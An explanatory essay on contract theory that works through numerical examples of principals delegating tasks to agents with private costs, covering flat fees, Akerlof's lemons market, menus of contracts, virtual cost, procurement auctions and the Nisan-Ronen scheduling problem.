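# Delegating tasks to agents who privately know their costs

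## What goes wrong when only the agent knows which tasks are cheap?

In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies the design of incentives, the principal wants work done and sets the terms, and the agent does the work. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. An agent with several tasks usually has a fair idea which will be quick and which will take weeks, but the principal often doesn't. If the agent can choose, it will tend to pick the quick ones. Sometimes the principal would have made the same choice, but it is a problem when the slow tasks are the ones that matter.

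Laffont and Martimort (2001), in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, find an early version of this problem in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that masters and workmen make contracts although their interests differ. In Laffont and Martimort's account, the problem arises only when the agent has both different aims from the principal and private knowledge. If they shared the same aims, they would be a team whose members hold different information, and they would have to coordinate but have no reason to mislead each other. If the agent had no private knowledge, the principal could write a contract that dictates exactly what the agent does, so delegating would cost no more than doing the work oneself at the agent's costs.

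### Private costs, hidden information and hidden action

The private cost of a task is what it costs the agent to do it, when the agent knows this cost and the principal does not. In *Contract Theory*, Carroll (2021) interprets the cost of an action as either money the agent spends or the money equivalent of the displeasure of effort. Time and computation can be treated the same way. A cheap task is one with a low private cost for the agent, whatever its value to the principal. An agent's type is its private information, which here is its cost. Two agents who look identical from the outside but have costs of 20 and 60 are different types.

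Delegation itself produces some of the principal's ignorance. Only the tenant sees what weather the crop had, as Laffont and Martimort point out, and only the advocate who takes on a case learns how difficult it is. A defence ministry buys equipment without knowing exactly what the manufacturer spends to make it. Nobody in these cases need have lied, since the agent knows more just by being closer to the work.

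Economists call the problem hidden information, or adverse selection, when the agent knows its type before the principal sets the terms and uses that knowledge. They call it hidden action, or moral hazard, when the principal cannot see what the agent does after accepting the work. Adam Smith gives an example of hidden action. French landlords of his day supplied cattle to tenants who farmed for a share of the crop, and complained that the tenants kept using the animals for haulage. The tenants kept all the profits from haulage but had to share those from ploughing, and the landlords could not see how the tenants used the cattle.

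Choosing among tasks usually involves both hidden information and hidden action. A plumber may know that properly repairing a bathroom with a rotten floor would cost him more than the householder realises. If he turns the job down for that reason, he is using hidden information. If he accepts it but patches what he should have replaced to avoid the extra cost, he is also taking a hidden action.

The agent can refuse any offer, so a contract must satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. A courier who can earn 15 an hour elsewhere will not take a round that comes to 12 an hour. A contract is incentive compatible if each type of agent does best by choosing the option meant for it. Suppose a delivery firm pays one rate for easy rounds and a higher rate for hard ones, and takes the courier's word for which is which. The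 two rates are not incentive compatible, because couriers with easy rounds will report them as hard to get the higher rate.

An information rent is what an agent earns above its cost because the principal does not know that cost. Suppose a householder values a freshly painted room at 80, and the decorator's cost is either 20 or 60. To be sure of a deal, the householder has to pay 60, which gives a decorator whose cost is 20 a rent of 40. The householder could instead offer 20, which a decorator whose cost is 60 would refuse. Offering 60 leaves the householder a certain gain of 20, while offering 20 leaves a gain of 60 if the decorator accepts, so the low offer is better on average whenever the chance of a low-cost decorator is above one third. The principal then gives up some work worth more than its cost to avoid overpaying for the rest, which Laffont and Martimort call a shut-down of the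 less efficient type.

Risk aversion means preferring a certain payment to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse driver would rather have 200 for the day than toss a coin for 400 or nothing, so a principal who wants him to accept a gamble has to pay him extra.

### A flat fee for tasks of unknown cost

Suppose a principal has a long list of tasks to offer one agent. The tasks' costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and only the agent knows the cost of each. A task of cost *c* is worth 20 + 1.2*c* to the principal. A backlog of software bugs might look like this if the bugs that take longest to trace also tend to do the most damage.

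A task that costs *c* yields a surplus, its value minus its cost, of 20 + 0.2*c*. Every task is therefore worth doing, and the surplus rises from 20 for the cheapest task to 40 for the most expensive. The average task costs 50, is worth 80 and yields a surplus of 30.

A principal who could see the costs would pay *c* for each task, which just satisfies the participation constraint, and keep the whole 30 on average. This principal cannot see the costs, so it posts a single fee *p* for any task.

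The agent accepts a task when the fee covers its cost, that is, when *c* is at most *p*. Because costs run evenly up to 100, a share *p*/100 of the list passes that test. The accepted tasks have costs between 0 and *p*, so their average cost is *p*/2 and their average value is 20 + 1.2 × *p*/2, or 20 + 0.6*p*. The principal pays *p* for each and keeps 20 − 0.4*p*. Multiplying by the share of tasks that the agent accepts gives the principal's gain per task offered:

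(*p*/100) × (20 − 0.4*p*) = 0.2*p* − 0.004*p*²

The principal's gain per task offered is largest at a fee of 25, where its slope, 0.2 − 0.008*p*, is zero. At that fee, the agent does the cheapest quarter of the list, and the principal keeps 10 on each of those tasks, or 2.5 per task offered.

| Fee | Share of tasks done | Average value of tasks done | Gain per task done | Gain per task offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
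| 10 | 10% | 26 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 25% | 35 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 75% | 65 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 80 | −20 | −20 |

A fee of 100 would get every task done, but the principal would lose an average of 20 per task because the work is worth 80 on average.

The principal stops at a fee of 25, even though the next task costs the agent just over 25 and is worth 50 to the principal, because a higher fee would also apply to the cheaper tasks. Out of every hundred tasks, raising the fee from 25 to 26 adds one, for a gain of about 25. But the principal must then pay one unit more for each of the 25 tasks the agent was already willing to do, which cancels that gain.

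Offering 25 is the principal's best choice given what it knows, but the result is still poor. Principal and agent together realise only 5.6 of the possible 30 per task offered, with 2.5 going to the principal and about 3.1 to the agent as information rent. The finished tasks are worth 35 each on average, while the undone ones are worth 95. If only a quarter of the list could be finished, the best quarter would be the costliest tasks, with an average surplus of 37.5. The agent instead does the cheapest quarter, where the average surplus is 22.5.

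### The likeness to used cars

"The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof, 1970) describes the same mechanism in the used-car market. Owners learn over time whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the cars for sale are worse on average than the cars on the road. Buyers expect this and offer less, and then owners of middling cars stop selling too.

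Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), showed that this process can continue until trade stops entirely. In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality up to *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same holds at every price, so no cars are sold.

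A task's cost plays the same role here as a car's quality in Akerlof's market. Both set the least that the informed side will accept, and the other side's value rises with them, so a low price attracts exactly the items the buyer wants least. The cheapest quarter of tasks is still delegated only because each task's value includes a fixed 20. Without it, each task would be worth 1.2*c*, and delegation would collapse as trade does in Akerlof's market. The average accepted task would be worth 0.6*p* against a fee of *p*, so the principal would do best to offer nothing.

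Akerlof saw the same problem in medical insurance for the old, where textbooks already used the term "adverse selection". As the premium rises, the people who still want the policy are increasingly those who know they will need it. He cited a 1956 American survey in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and 31% of those over 65. He claimed only that the figures did not contradict his argument. That caution is reasonable, since older people might lack insurance for other reasons, such as lower incomes.

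The losses in these examples arise because one side knows more than the other. Akerlof compares his collapsed market with one in which owners know no more about their cars than buyers do. The average car is then worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and cars sell at prices in between. The same is true of the list of tasks. An agent who had to commit before learning any of the costs would expect a cost of 50 per task and would accept a fee of 50 per task for the whole list. The principal would get work worth 80 per task on average and keep the full surplus of 30. A risk-averse agent would want somewhat more, say 55, to accept the risk of drawing a run of hard tasks, and the principal would still keep 25. However, an agent who had signed such a contract and then drew a task that costs 90 would have a strong incentive to look for a way out.

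The collapse also depends on how steeply value rises with cost. In Akerlof's example, buyers value cars at only 1.5 times what owners do. If they valued them at more than twice as much, cars of average quality *p*/2 would be worth more than *p* to them and the market would function. With tasks, the principal's best fee rises as the 1.2 rises, and once the 1.2 reaches 1.8, the best fee is 100 and the agent does every task. Hard tasks go undone when they are worth more to the principal than easy ones, but not by enough to justify overpaying for the easy ones.

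### When taking the cheap tasks is the right thing to do

Now suppose every task is worth 80, the previous average, and costs still run from 0 to 100. Tasks that cost more than 80 are no longer worth doing. The others each yield a surplus of 80 − *c*, which is largest for the cheapest tasks, so an agent that starts with the cheapest does them in the order the principal would choose.

The agent's choice is sound here, but the principal still does not pay enough, because a higher fee would mean paying more rent. At a fee *p* the agent accepts a share *p*/100 of the tasks and the principal keeps 80 − *p* on each, for an average gain of (*p*/100) × (80 − *p*) per task offered. The principal's best fee is 40, which gives a gain of 16. Tasks that cost between 40 and 80 stay undone, although each is worth more than it costs, because to get the task that costs 41, the principal would have to pay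 41 for the task that costs 3 as well. The same problem held the fee at 25 in the earlier example, but the loss is much smaller this time. The principal and agent realise 24 of a possible surplus of 32 per task offered, or three quarters, against less than a fifth before.

With more than one agent, picking the cheap tasks can be useful. For example, a client might have two documents to translate, a contract and a medicine leaflet, each worth 80 to the client, and two translators, one trained as a lawyer and the other as a nurse. The contract would cost the lawyer 10 and the leaflet would cost her 60, while the nurse's costs are the reverse. If each takes her cheap task, the total cost is 20 and the surplus is 140. If they swap, the cost is 120 and the surplus is 40. A client who offers 30 for either document and lets the translators choose gets the better arrangement without knowing which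 of them is the lawyer.

This works because a task's cost depends on who does it, and nothing about the leaflet makes it hard for everyone. If two agents' costs for each task were drawn independently from the range 0 to 100, the lower cost would average 33, against 50 for an agent picked at random, and letting the agents choose their own tasks would save the difference. But if a task that is hard for one agent is hard for all, a second agent doesn't help, because both want the same easy tasks and avoid the rest.

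The agent's choice of cheap tasks does serious harm when three conditions all hold. The first is that either costlier tasks are worth more to the principal or the principal needs every task done. Needing every task can cause harm even when all the tasks are worth the same. For example, if a job consists of four tasks that are useless separately, and the agent accepts each one independently with a 40% chance, the whole job gets finished about one time in forty.

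The problem also requires that the principal be unable to set pay by difficulty. A garage that can look up the standard hours for a gearbox job and a headlamp job pays its mechanics accordingly, so they have little reason to compete for the headlamp jobs. Auctions and menus of contracts can sometimes reveal part of what the agent knows, but a single posted fee cannot.

Finally, the problem arises only if the agent can choose which tasks to take. A taxi driver who has to take whoever is next in the queue cannot turn passengers down to wait for an airport trip.

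The flat-fee example shows the direction of the effect and how its strength depends on the link between value and cost, but it does not predict that a real workforce will leave three quarters of the work undone. Carroll calls the models of contract theory "toy" models, gross simplifications whose purpose is to develop concepts, and this example is simpler than most of his. It assumes an agent that cares only about the fee less the cost, a principal that knows how costs are distributed, and a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. People who deal with each other repeatedly can do much better, since an agent who leaves all the hard tasks this month may get no tasks next month. Laffont and Martimort note that sufficiently patient parties can get close to the efficient result. They also grant that norms shape much of what people do in groups.

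### Refusing, doing badly and shifting effort

An agent can avoid a costly task without turning it down. The standard terms for this come from health care, where many hospitals receive a flat fee per case, set in advance. Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, modelled two providers that compete for patients and named three things they may do. Dumping is explicitly avoiding high-cost patients. Skimping is giving those patients too little service. Creaming is giving low-cost patients too much service to attract more of them. When the payment is fixed in advance, the providers in the model cream the mild cases and skimp on the severe ones, and whenever they dump severe cases they also skimp on severe cases. Paying hospitals whatever they spend removes the reason to avoid costly patients, but the providers then give everyone too much service, so a principal that can tie pay to cost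 may still end up with waste.

Outside hospitals, dumping corresponds to refusing costly tasks, as the agent does in the flat-fee example, and skimping corresponds to accepting them and doing them badly. The two can look the same in the totals. Ellis and McGuire (1996) studied this problem using records of psychiatric discharges in New Hampshire under Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. When the payment rule changes and average spending per patient falls, hospitals may be doing less for the same patients, which Ellis and McGuire call a moral hazard effect, or seeing different patients, which they call a selection effect. Patients may also have moved between hospitals that treat similar patients differently. These explanations can't be told apart from the average alone, and they call for different remedies, because closer checks on care don't help patients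 the hospital never admitted.

The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose that 5 of the decorator's cost of 20 or 60 is the effort of working carefully, which the householder cannot observe. Careful work turns out well 80% of the time and careless work 40%, and the job's value of 80 is its average when he works carefully. The householder can pay a bonus for a good result but must still cover the decorator's other costs when the result is poor. Care raises the chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to make up for the 5 that care costs him. With a bonus of 12.5, a careful decorator collects 10 in bonuses on average, which is 5 more than his care costs him.

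This 5 is also a rent, and the householder pays it whichever decorator turns up. A cheap decorator on the generous terms now earns 45 above his cost, 40 for his private knowledge and 5 for his unseen effort. The generous offer now leaves the householder 15, and the low offer leaves 55 if the decorator accepts it. The low offer is now better once the chance of a cheap decorator passes 27%, down from a third. Laffont and Martimort show more generally that, if the agent is not risk averse, the two rents add up and the need to pay for effort gives the principal more reason to make offers that only the low-cost type accepts.

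In the third form, the agent accepts and finishes every job but moves effort from the costly part of the job to the cheap part. Smith's tenants did something close to this with their landlords' cattle. Ellis's list has no exact counterpart, though a hospital that creams and skimps at once is shifting effort within its caseload. This form is the hardest of the three to catch, because a principal who counts finished jobs finds the right number. A cleaner paid a fixed rate per room can do the floors, never touch the tops of the cupboards, and still report every room as finished.

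## Can the principal get agents to reveal their costs?

A principal who offers a single fee learns only whether the agent accepts it. The principal could instead ask what the work costs, but an agent who expects a higher figure to bring higher pay will exaggerate. To get an honest answer, the principal has to set terms under which the agent gains nothing by exaggerating, and such terms are expensive. Competition between agents lowers the expense but has its own weaknesses.

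### The revelation principle

A principal could draw information out of an agent in many ways, such as haggling, demanding accounts, or publishing a list of prices for different amounts of work. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through them all. The principal can achieve the result of any such procedure by asking the agent to state its type, on terms that make the truth the agent's best answer.

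The proof starts with any procedure in which a low-cost agent does best by sending one message and a high-cost agent does best by sending another. The principal announces that the agent only has to state its cost, and that the principal will act as if the agent had sent the best message for that cost. An agent who lies gets the result of the other type's message, which it could have sent under the old procedure but preferred not to. It therefore has no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same as before.

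Laffont and Martimort trace the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work on voting, and its name to a 1982 paper by David Baron and Roger Myerson on regulating monopolies. Myerson extended the principle that same year to agents who also take hidden actions, according to *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024). In this version, the principal asks for the agent's type, recommends an action, and sets terms under which the agent does best by reporting truthfully and following the recommendation. If there are finitely many possible types and actions, finding the best terms is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

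Under the revelation principle, the principal still has to pay agents to report their costs honestly. The principle also assumes that the principal keeps to the announced terms after hearing their reports, which can be hard.

### A menu for two types

In practice, the principal can learn an agent's cost without asking, by offering a menu of contracts, one for each possible cost, and seeing which one the agent chooses.

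Suppose a principal buys a quantity *q* of a good, which it values at 100*q* − *q*²/2. The first unit is worth almost 100, and each further unit is worth one less than the one before. The agent's cost per unit is either 40 or 60, with equal probability.

A principal who knew the agent's cost would buy until the value of another unit, 100 − *q*, fell to the cost of making it, so it would buy 60 units from a low-cost agent and 40 from a high-cost agent. It would pay just enough to cover the agent's cost, which happens to be 2,400 in both cases (60 × 40 and 40 × 60). The principal's profit would be 1,800 with the low-cost agent and 800 with the high-cost agent, or 1,300 on average.

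Offering these two contracts as a menu doesn't get agents to reveal their costs, because a low-cost agent can collect 2,400 for making either 60 units or 40. It will choose 40 units, which cost it only 1,600, and keep 800. To get a low-cost agent to make 60 units, the principal must raise the payment for 60 units to 3,200, so that this contract also leaves the agent 800. The principal then earns 1,000 from a low-cost agent and 800 from a high-cost agent, an average of 900.

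The principal can do better by buying less from the high-cost agent. A low-cost agent posing as a high-cost one saves 20 on every unit it makes, so its rent is 20 times the high-cost quantity. Cutting that quantity from 40 to 39 saves the principal 20 in rent when the agent is low-cost and loses only 0.5 when the agent is high-cost, because the fortieth unit was worth barely more than it cost. Each further cut loses a little more, and the principal should stop when the last unit is worth 20 more than it costs, which is at 20 units, where another unit is worth 80 and costs 60.

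The same answer comes from writing the average profit as a function of the high-cost quantity *q*, with the low-cost quantity fixed at 60:

½ × 1,800 + ½ × (40*q* − *q*²/2) − ½ × 20*q* = 900 + 10*q* − *q*²/4

This expression is largest at *q* = 20, where it equals 1,000.

| Terms | Low-cost agent | High-cost agent | Low-cost agent's rent | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 60 units for 2,400 | 40 units for 2,400 | 0 | 1,300 |
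| One contract for everyone | 40 units for 2,400 | 40 units for 2,400 | 800 | 800 |
| Menu with quantities of 60 and 40 | 60 units for 3,200 | 40 units for 2,400 | 800 | 900 |
| Contract for the low-cost agent only | 60 units for 2,400 | refuses | 0 | 900 |
| Best menu | 60 units for 2,800 | 20 units for 1,200 | 400 | 1,000 |

The best menu is incentive compatible. A low-cost agent earns 400 from either contract, and the principal could break the tie by paying 1 more for the large contract, which is 60 units for 2,800. A high-cost agent would lose 800 on the large contract, so it takes the small one and breaks even.

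The principal is 300 worse off on average than if it knew the agent's cost. Of this, 200 goes to the agent as rent. The other 100 is waste, because the high-cost agent makes 20 units fewer than is efficient. Laffont and Martimort show that the same pattern holds whenever there are two types of agent and the value of extra units declines. The low-cost agent produces the efficient quantity and earns a rent, while the high-cost agent produces too little and earns no rent. The principal cuts the high-cost agent's quantity further when a low cost is more likely. In this example, the principal does best to stop dealing with high-cost agents once the chance of a low-cost agent reaches two thirds.

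Because of this waste, it also matters whether the principal can commit to the original contracts. When an agent picks the 20-unit contract, the principal knows that its cost is 60 and that another 20 units would be worth more than they cost. Both would gain from adding them. But a low-cost agent who expects the extra order will also pick the 20-unit contract and wait for it.

### Many possible costs

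Actual costs can take many values. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that the agent's cost per unit is at most *c*, and let *f*(*c*) be the density of costs at *c*, which measures how common that cost is. An agent with cost *c* can always imitate one whose cost is slightly higher, and that agent can imitate the next. The rents add up along this chain, so an agent's rent is the sum of the quantities that the principal buys from all costlier types:

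rent(*c*) = ∫ *q*(*x*) d*x*, from *c* to the highest possible cost

Buying one more unit from agents with cost *c* therefore raises the rent of every cheaper agent. Those cheaper agents are a share *F*(*c*) of the total, while the agents who deliver the extra unit number only *f*(*c*). Per unit delivered, the principal pays *c* for production and *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) in additional rent. It should buy as if the cost were

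*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

Economists call this the virtual cost. In the two-type example, the high-cost agent's virtual cost was 60 + 20 = 80. If costs are instead spread evenly from 40 to 60, then *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is *c* − 40, and the principal buys 140 − 2*c* units instead of the 100 − *c* it would buy if it knew the cost. An agent with a cost of 40 still makes 60 units, but one with a cost of 50 makes 40 instead of 50, and one with a cost of 60 makes 20 instead of 40. The same rule gives the fee of 25 in the flat-fee example, because 20 + 1.2*c* equals the virtual cost of 2*c* when *c* is 25. No menu can therefore beat that fee for a task on its own.

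The rule comes from *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982), where the principal is a regulator who sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumers' benefit and the firm's profit. A regulator who cares only about consumers adds all of *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) to the cost, while one who gives profit half as much weight as consumers' benefit adds half of it, because the firm's rent is then only a partial loss.

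To follow the rule, a regulator must know how costs are distributed and be able to pay subsidies, but real regulators often can't meet one or both requirements. Guo and Shmaya (2025) studied the same problem for a regulator who wants a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, ruled out subsidies and found conditions under which a price cap is the best policy. A cap is far easier to run than a schedule of prices and subsidies, but under other conditions the best cap drives the highest-cost firms out of the market.

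### When the agent can also cut its costs

Baron and Myerson assume that the firm cannot change its cost. Most firms can lower their costs through effort, but a regulator who reads the accounts sees only the final figure and cannot tell whether a low cost reflects an easy job or hard work. Laffont and Tirole (1986) studied this combination of hidden information and hidden action in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*.

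To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a project would cost 100 if it is easy and 110 if it is hard, before any effort to economise. The two cases are equally likely, and only the firm knows which it faces. Reducing the cost by *e* takes effort that the firm dislikes as much as losing *e*²/40, which is 2.5 for a saving of 10 and 10 for a saving of 20. A saving of 20 is efficient in both cases, because any further saving would be smaller than the cost of the extra effort. The total cost, including effort, is then 90 for the easy project and 100 for the hard one.

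If the principal requires a final cost of 90 on the hard job, the firm with the easy job can match that figure by saving only 10 instead of 20. This spares it effort worth 7.5, so the principal must pay it a rent of 7.5 to get its full effort. If the principal accepts a final cost of 100 on the hard job, the rent falls to 2.5. This is better for the principal because, although the full cost of the hard job rises from 100 to 102.5, average spending falls from 98.75 to 97.5.

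The principal can offer these terms as a menu of two contracts. One pays a fixed price of 92.5, and the firm keeps every unit it saves. The other repays 102.5 for a project that comes in at 100, and the firm gains nothing by saving more. The firm with the easy job takes the fixed price and works hard, while the firm with the hard job takes the other contract and works half as hard. Laffont and Tirole found that when costs can take any value in a range, the best way to share overruns is linear, so the firm bears a set fraction of each unit over its target. An efficient firm chooses a contract with a high fraction, and an inefficient firm chooses one with a low fraction.

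Contracts used in practice are cruder, but this may matter less than one would expect. In a 2003 result cited in *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, William Rogerson showed that when costs are uniformly distributed, a menu with only a fixed-price contract and a cost-reimbursement contract achieves at least three quarters of the surplus of the fully optimal menu.

Getting agents to reveal their costs is harder when the principal deals with them repeatedly. Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their model to a regulator and a firm who meet more than once, but the two-type menu is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the principal returns next year and uses what it has learned. A low-cost agent that takes the 60-unit contract earns 400 this year, but next year the principal will offer it 2,400 for 60 units, which only covers its costs. If it poses as a high-cost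 agent, it earns 400 this year and 800 next year. To get an honest choice in the first year, the principal would have to pay 3,600 for the 60 units. That is just enough to cover a high-cost agent's costs too, so the menu barely separates the two types. The prospect of worse terms later gives efficient agents a reason to hide their efficiency, which economists call the ratchet effect.

### Letting the agents bid

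A principal with several possible agents can make them compete. In a second-price procurement auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the principal pays the winner the second-lowest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this kind of auction in 1961.

Bidding one's true cost is the best policy whatever the others bid, because an agent's own bid determines only whether he wins, while the lowest rival bid determines how much he receives. Suppose a roofer's cost is 40 and the lowest rival bid is 60. He wins with any bid below 60 and receives 60, so raising his bid to 55 gains him nothing, and raising it to 65 loses him a job that would have earned him a profit of 20. If the lowest rival bid is 30, he can win only by bidding less than 30, and he would then receive 30 for work that costs him 40.

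The winner still earns a rent equal to the gap between its own cost and the runner-up's. If two agents' costs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100, the lower cost averages about 33 and the higher about 67, so the winner's rent averages about 33. With nine agents, the average rent is 10.

The principal can reduce the rent further by refusing bids above a cap. If every task is worth 80, the best cap is 40, because the virtual cost of 2*c* reaches 80 at *c* = 40. This is also the best fee to offer a single agent. Adding a second bidder raises the share of tasks done from 40% to 64% and the principal's gain per task offered from 16 to about 28.

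Auctions do especially well, and posted fees do badly, when a task is equally hard for every agent and they all know its cost. They all bid that cost, so the winner earns no rent. In the flat-fee example, two such agents bidding separately for each task would do the whole list and leave the principal the full surplus of 30 per task. But if the agents share a cost and can only estimate it, the winner is likely to be the one who underestimated it most. Laffont and Martimort note that economists came to understand this "winner's curse" through studies of bidding for oil-drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Bidding one's honest estimate is no longer the best policy, so bidders who know about the curse add a margin to their estimates.

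### Assigning tasks to machines

An auction that gives each task to the agent with the lowest cost keeps the total cost down, but the principal may care about something else, such as when the last task is finished. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied this problem in the work that founded algorithmic mechanism design. In their model, a principal must assign a set of tasks to *n* machines. Each machine belongs to an owner who alone knows how long it needs for each task. The owner's gain is the payment received minus the time the machine actually spends. The principal wants to minimise the makespan, which is the time at which the last machine finishes.

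Nisan and Ronen's MinWork mechanism runs a separate second-price auction for each task. Owners do best to report their true times, for the same reason that the roofer does best to bid his true cost. But MinWork can spread the work badly, as two agents with two tasks are enough to show:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Agent B | 11 hours | 11 hours |

Agent A wins both auctions and receives 11 for each task, a rent of 2 in total. The work takes 20 hours, but would have taken 11 if Agent B had done one of the tasks.

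With *n* machines, MinWork takes at most *n* times as long as the best schedule. MinWork minimises the total hours of work, so its total is no larger than the best schedule's. The best schedule's total is at most *n* times its makespan, because no machine runs for longer than the makespan. MinWork's own makespan can't exceed its total hours, even if it puts all the work on one machine, so the bound follows. For two machines the factor is at most 2, and the example comes close to it.

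The principal can't just collect the reports and compute the best schedule, because agents would then have reason to misreport. Suppose four tasks each take either of two agents one hour, and a truthful mechanism gives each agent two of them. Now suppose that A's two tasks become almost instant for A, while B's two tasks become very slightly slower for A. The best schedule would move one of B's tasks to A and finish in about an hour, but no truthful mechanism can do this. A's report can affect its pay only through the tasks it gets, so A is in effect choosing from a price list that depends on B's report. A already preferred its own two tasks at those prices, and now they take A less time and the others take more. A therefore keeps the same two tasks, and B needs two hours for the others, so the job takes about twice as long as necessary. With a few more steps, the argument also covers mechanisms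 that start from an uneven split.

Nisan and Ronen used reasoning of this kind to show that no truthful mechanism without random choices can guarantee a factor better than 2. They conjectured that the true limit for *n* machines was *n*, so that no such mechanism could beat MinWork's guarantee. When Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) returned to the question in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, the known limits were still small constants, and the best had been 2.61 for over a decade. A limit that grows with the square root of *n* followed. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) then proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. For any such mechanism, they construct a case in which one machine ends up with work that takes almost *n* times as long as it would if the machines shared it. Faster computers would not help, because the limit comes from the owners'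 private information and not from the difficulty of calculating schedules.

This result concerns the worst case, and there are several ways around it. Christodoulou and colleagues list a randomised mechanism that guarantees a factor of (*n* + 5)/2 if owners care only about their average gain. If every running time takes one of two values, "low" or "high", a mechanism without random choices can guarantee a factor of 2. If the machines differ only in overall speed, each owner's secret is a single number, and a truthful mechanism can reach the best schedule exactly. The difficulty arises when an agent can be quick at some tasks and slow at others, as is usually the case when delegating work to specialists.

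### Rents, collusion, complexity and quality

Menus and auctions both generally leave the agent a rent. The principal can avoid this, as with the list of tasks, by signing the contract before the agent learns its cost. Under Laffont and Martimort's method, the principal in the two-type example would sell the agent the whole undertaking for 1,300 and then pay it the full value of whatever it makes. The agent would make 60 units if its cost turned out low and 40 if high, as the principal wants. But it would gain 500 in the first case and lose 500 in the second, so the scheme needs a court that will enforce the contract even when the agent loses money.

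Bidders can also collude. Suppose the roofer with a cost of 40 has one rival, whose cost is 60, and the householder accepts bids up to 100. If the rival agrees to bid 100, the householder pays 100 instead of 60, and the two roofers can split the extra 40. The second-price rule makes this agreement unusually stable, because the rival would have to bid below 40 to take the job and would then lose at least 20 on it. If the householder instead paid the winner's own bid, the first roofer would have to bid close to 100 to profit from the agreement, and the rival could take the job by bidding a little less.

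Menus for agents with many separate costs are hard to design. An agent with ten tasks, each with a low or high cost, can be any of 1,024 types. The principal must stop each type from posing as any other, which creates over a million incentive constraints. It also becomes unclear whether the menu should raise or lower an agent's output. Laffont and Martimort show that with several goods, the best menu may have a high-cost agent make more of some goods than it would if the principal knew its costs. Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best terms when the principal can tailor randomised terms to each reported type, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of types. For some versions of the problem in which the principal must use simpler terms, computer scientists expect that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer.

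When the regulator can observe and set quality, it behaves much like quantity. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends Baron and Myerson's model to this case and finds that both quality and quantity are lower than they would be if the regulator knew the firm's costs. When the principal can't observe quality, a low bid may simply mean poor work. Suppose a careful builder has a cost of 60 and does work worth 120, while a careless one has a cost of 40 and does work worth 70. In a second-price auction, the careless builder wins and the client pays 60 for work worth 70, gaining 10. A client who offered a flat 60 and chose between the two at random would gain 35 on average.

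No menu can solve this problem either. A menu has to give the low-cost agent at least as much work as the high-cost agent, because otherwise one of them would prefer the other's contract. The client here wants to give more work to the careful builder, whose work costs 20 more but is worth 50 more. Laffont and Martimort call this non-responsiveness and show that the principal's best option can then be to offer everyone the same contract. Menus can also fail when a job has two parts and the agent can shift effort from one to the other.

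### Finding out before contracting

A principal may prefer to investigate the agent's costs before making an offer. Gan and colleagues give interviews and internships as examples. In the two-type example, the principal's average profit is 1,300 when it knows the cost and 1,000 when it doesn't, so a test that always reveals the cost is worth up to 300.

A less reliable test, which identifies each type correctly 80% of the time, is worth less than half as much. After a "low" result, the agent is low-cost with probability 80%, above the two-thirds threshold, so the principal offers only the low-cost contract and earns 1,440 on average. After a "high" result, the principal offers a menu in which the high-cost quantity is 35, close to the efficient 40, and earns 850. The average is 1,145, so the test is worth 145. The test also does some harm, because in one case out of ten a high-cost agent tests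 as low-cost and the principal does not deal with it at all.

Gan and colleagues show that choosing the best investigation is computationally hard in general but tractable in some settings. They weigh the cost of information against its benefit but do not consider that the agent may try to influence the result. This is a serious omission for interviews, since a low-cost candidate has an incentive to make the work sound difficult.

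Agents sometimes volunteer information about their costs. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) study when an agent gains by telling the principal about a measurement that tracks its costs. They assume that the principal doesn't know the measurement exists until the agent reveals it, but can then verify it. They find that agents prefer to reveal measurements that single out their hardest tasks and conceal those that single out their easiest. For example, a university might tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols but not mention the private donations it expects.

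The case where every task is worth 80 to the principal and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 shows why. With a single fee of 40, the agent gains an average of 8 per task offered. If the agent reveals which tasks cost more than 50, the principal offers 65 for those and keeps the fee at 40 for the rest. The agent then accepts some costly tasks it previously refused, and its average gain rises to about 9.1. If the agent instead reveals which tasks cost less than 20, the principal cuts the fee for those to 20 and offers 50 for the rest, and the agent's average gain falls to 6.5. The principal would profit from either piece of information, but it can expect the agent to reveal only the first.

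### Using agents' reluctance to lie

All these schemes assume that agents will lie whenever lying benefits them. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tests whether a principal can do better by relying on people's dislike of lying. It cites a review of 90 papers in which about 40,000 participants in 47 countries reported an outcome only they could see, such as a die roll. On average, the participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

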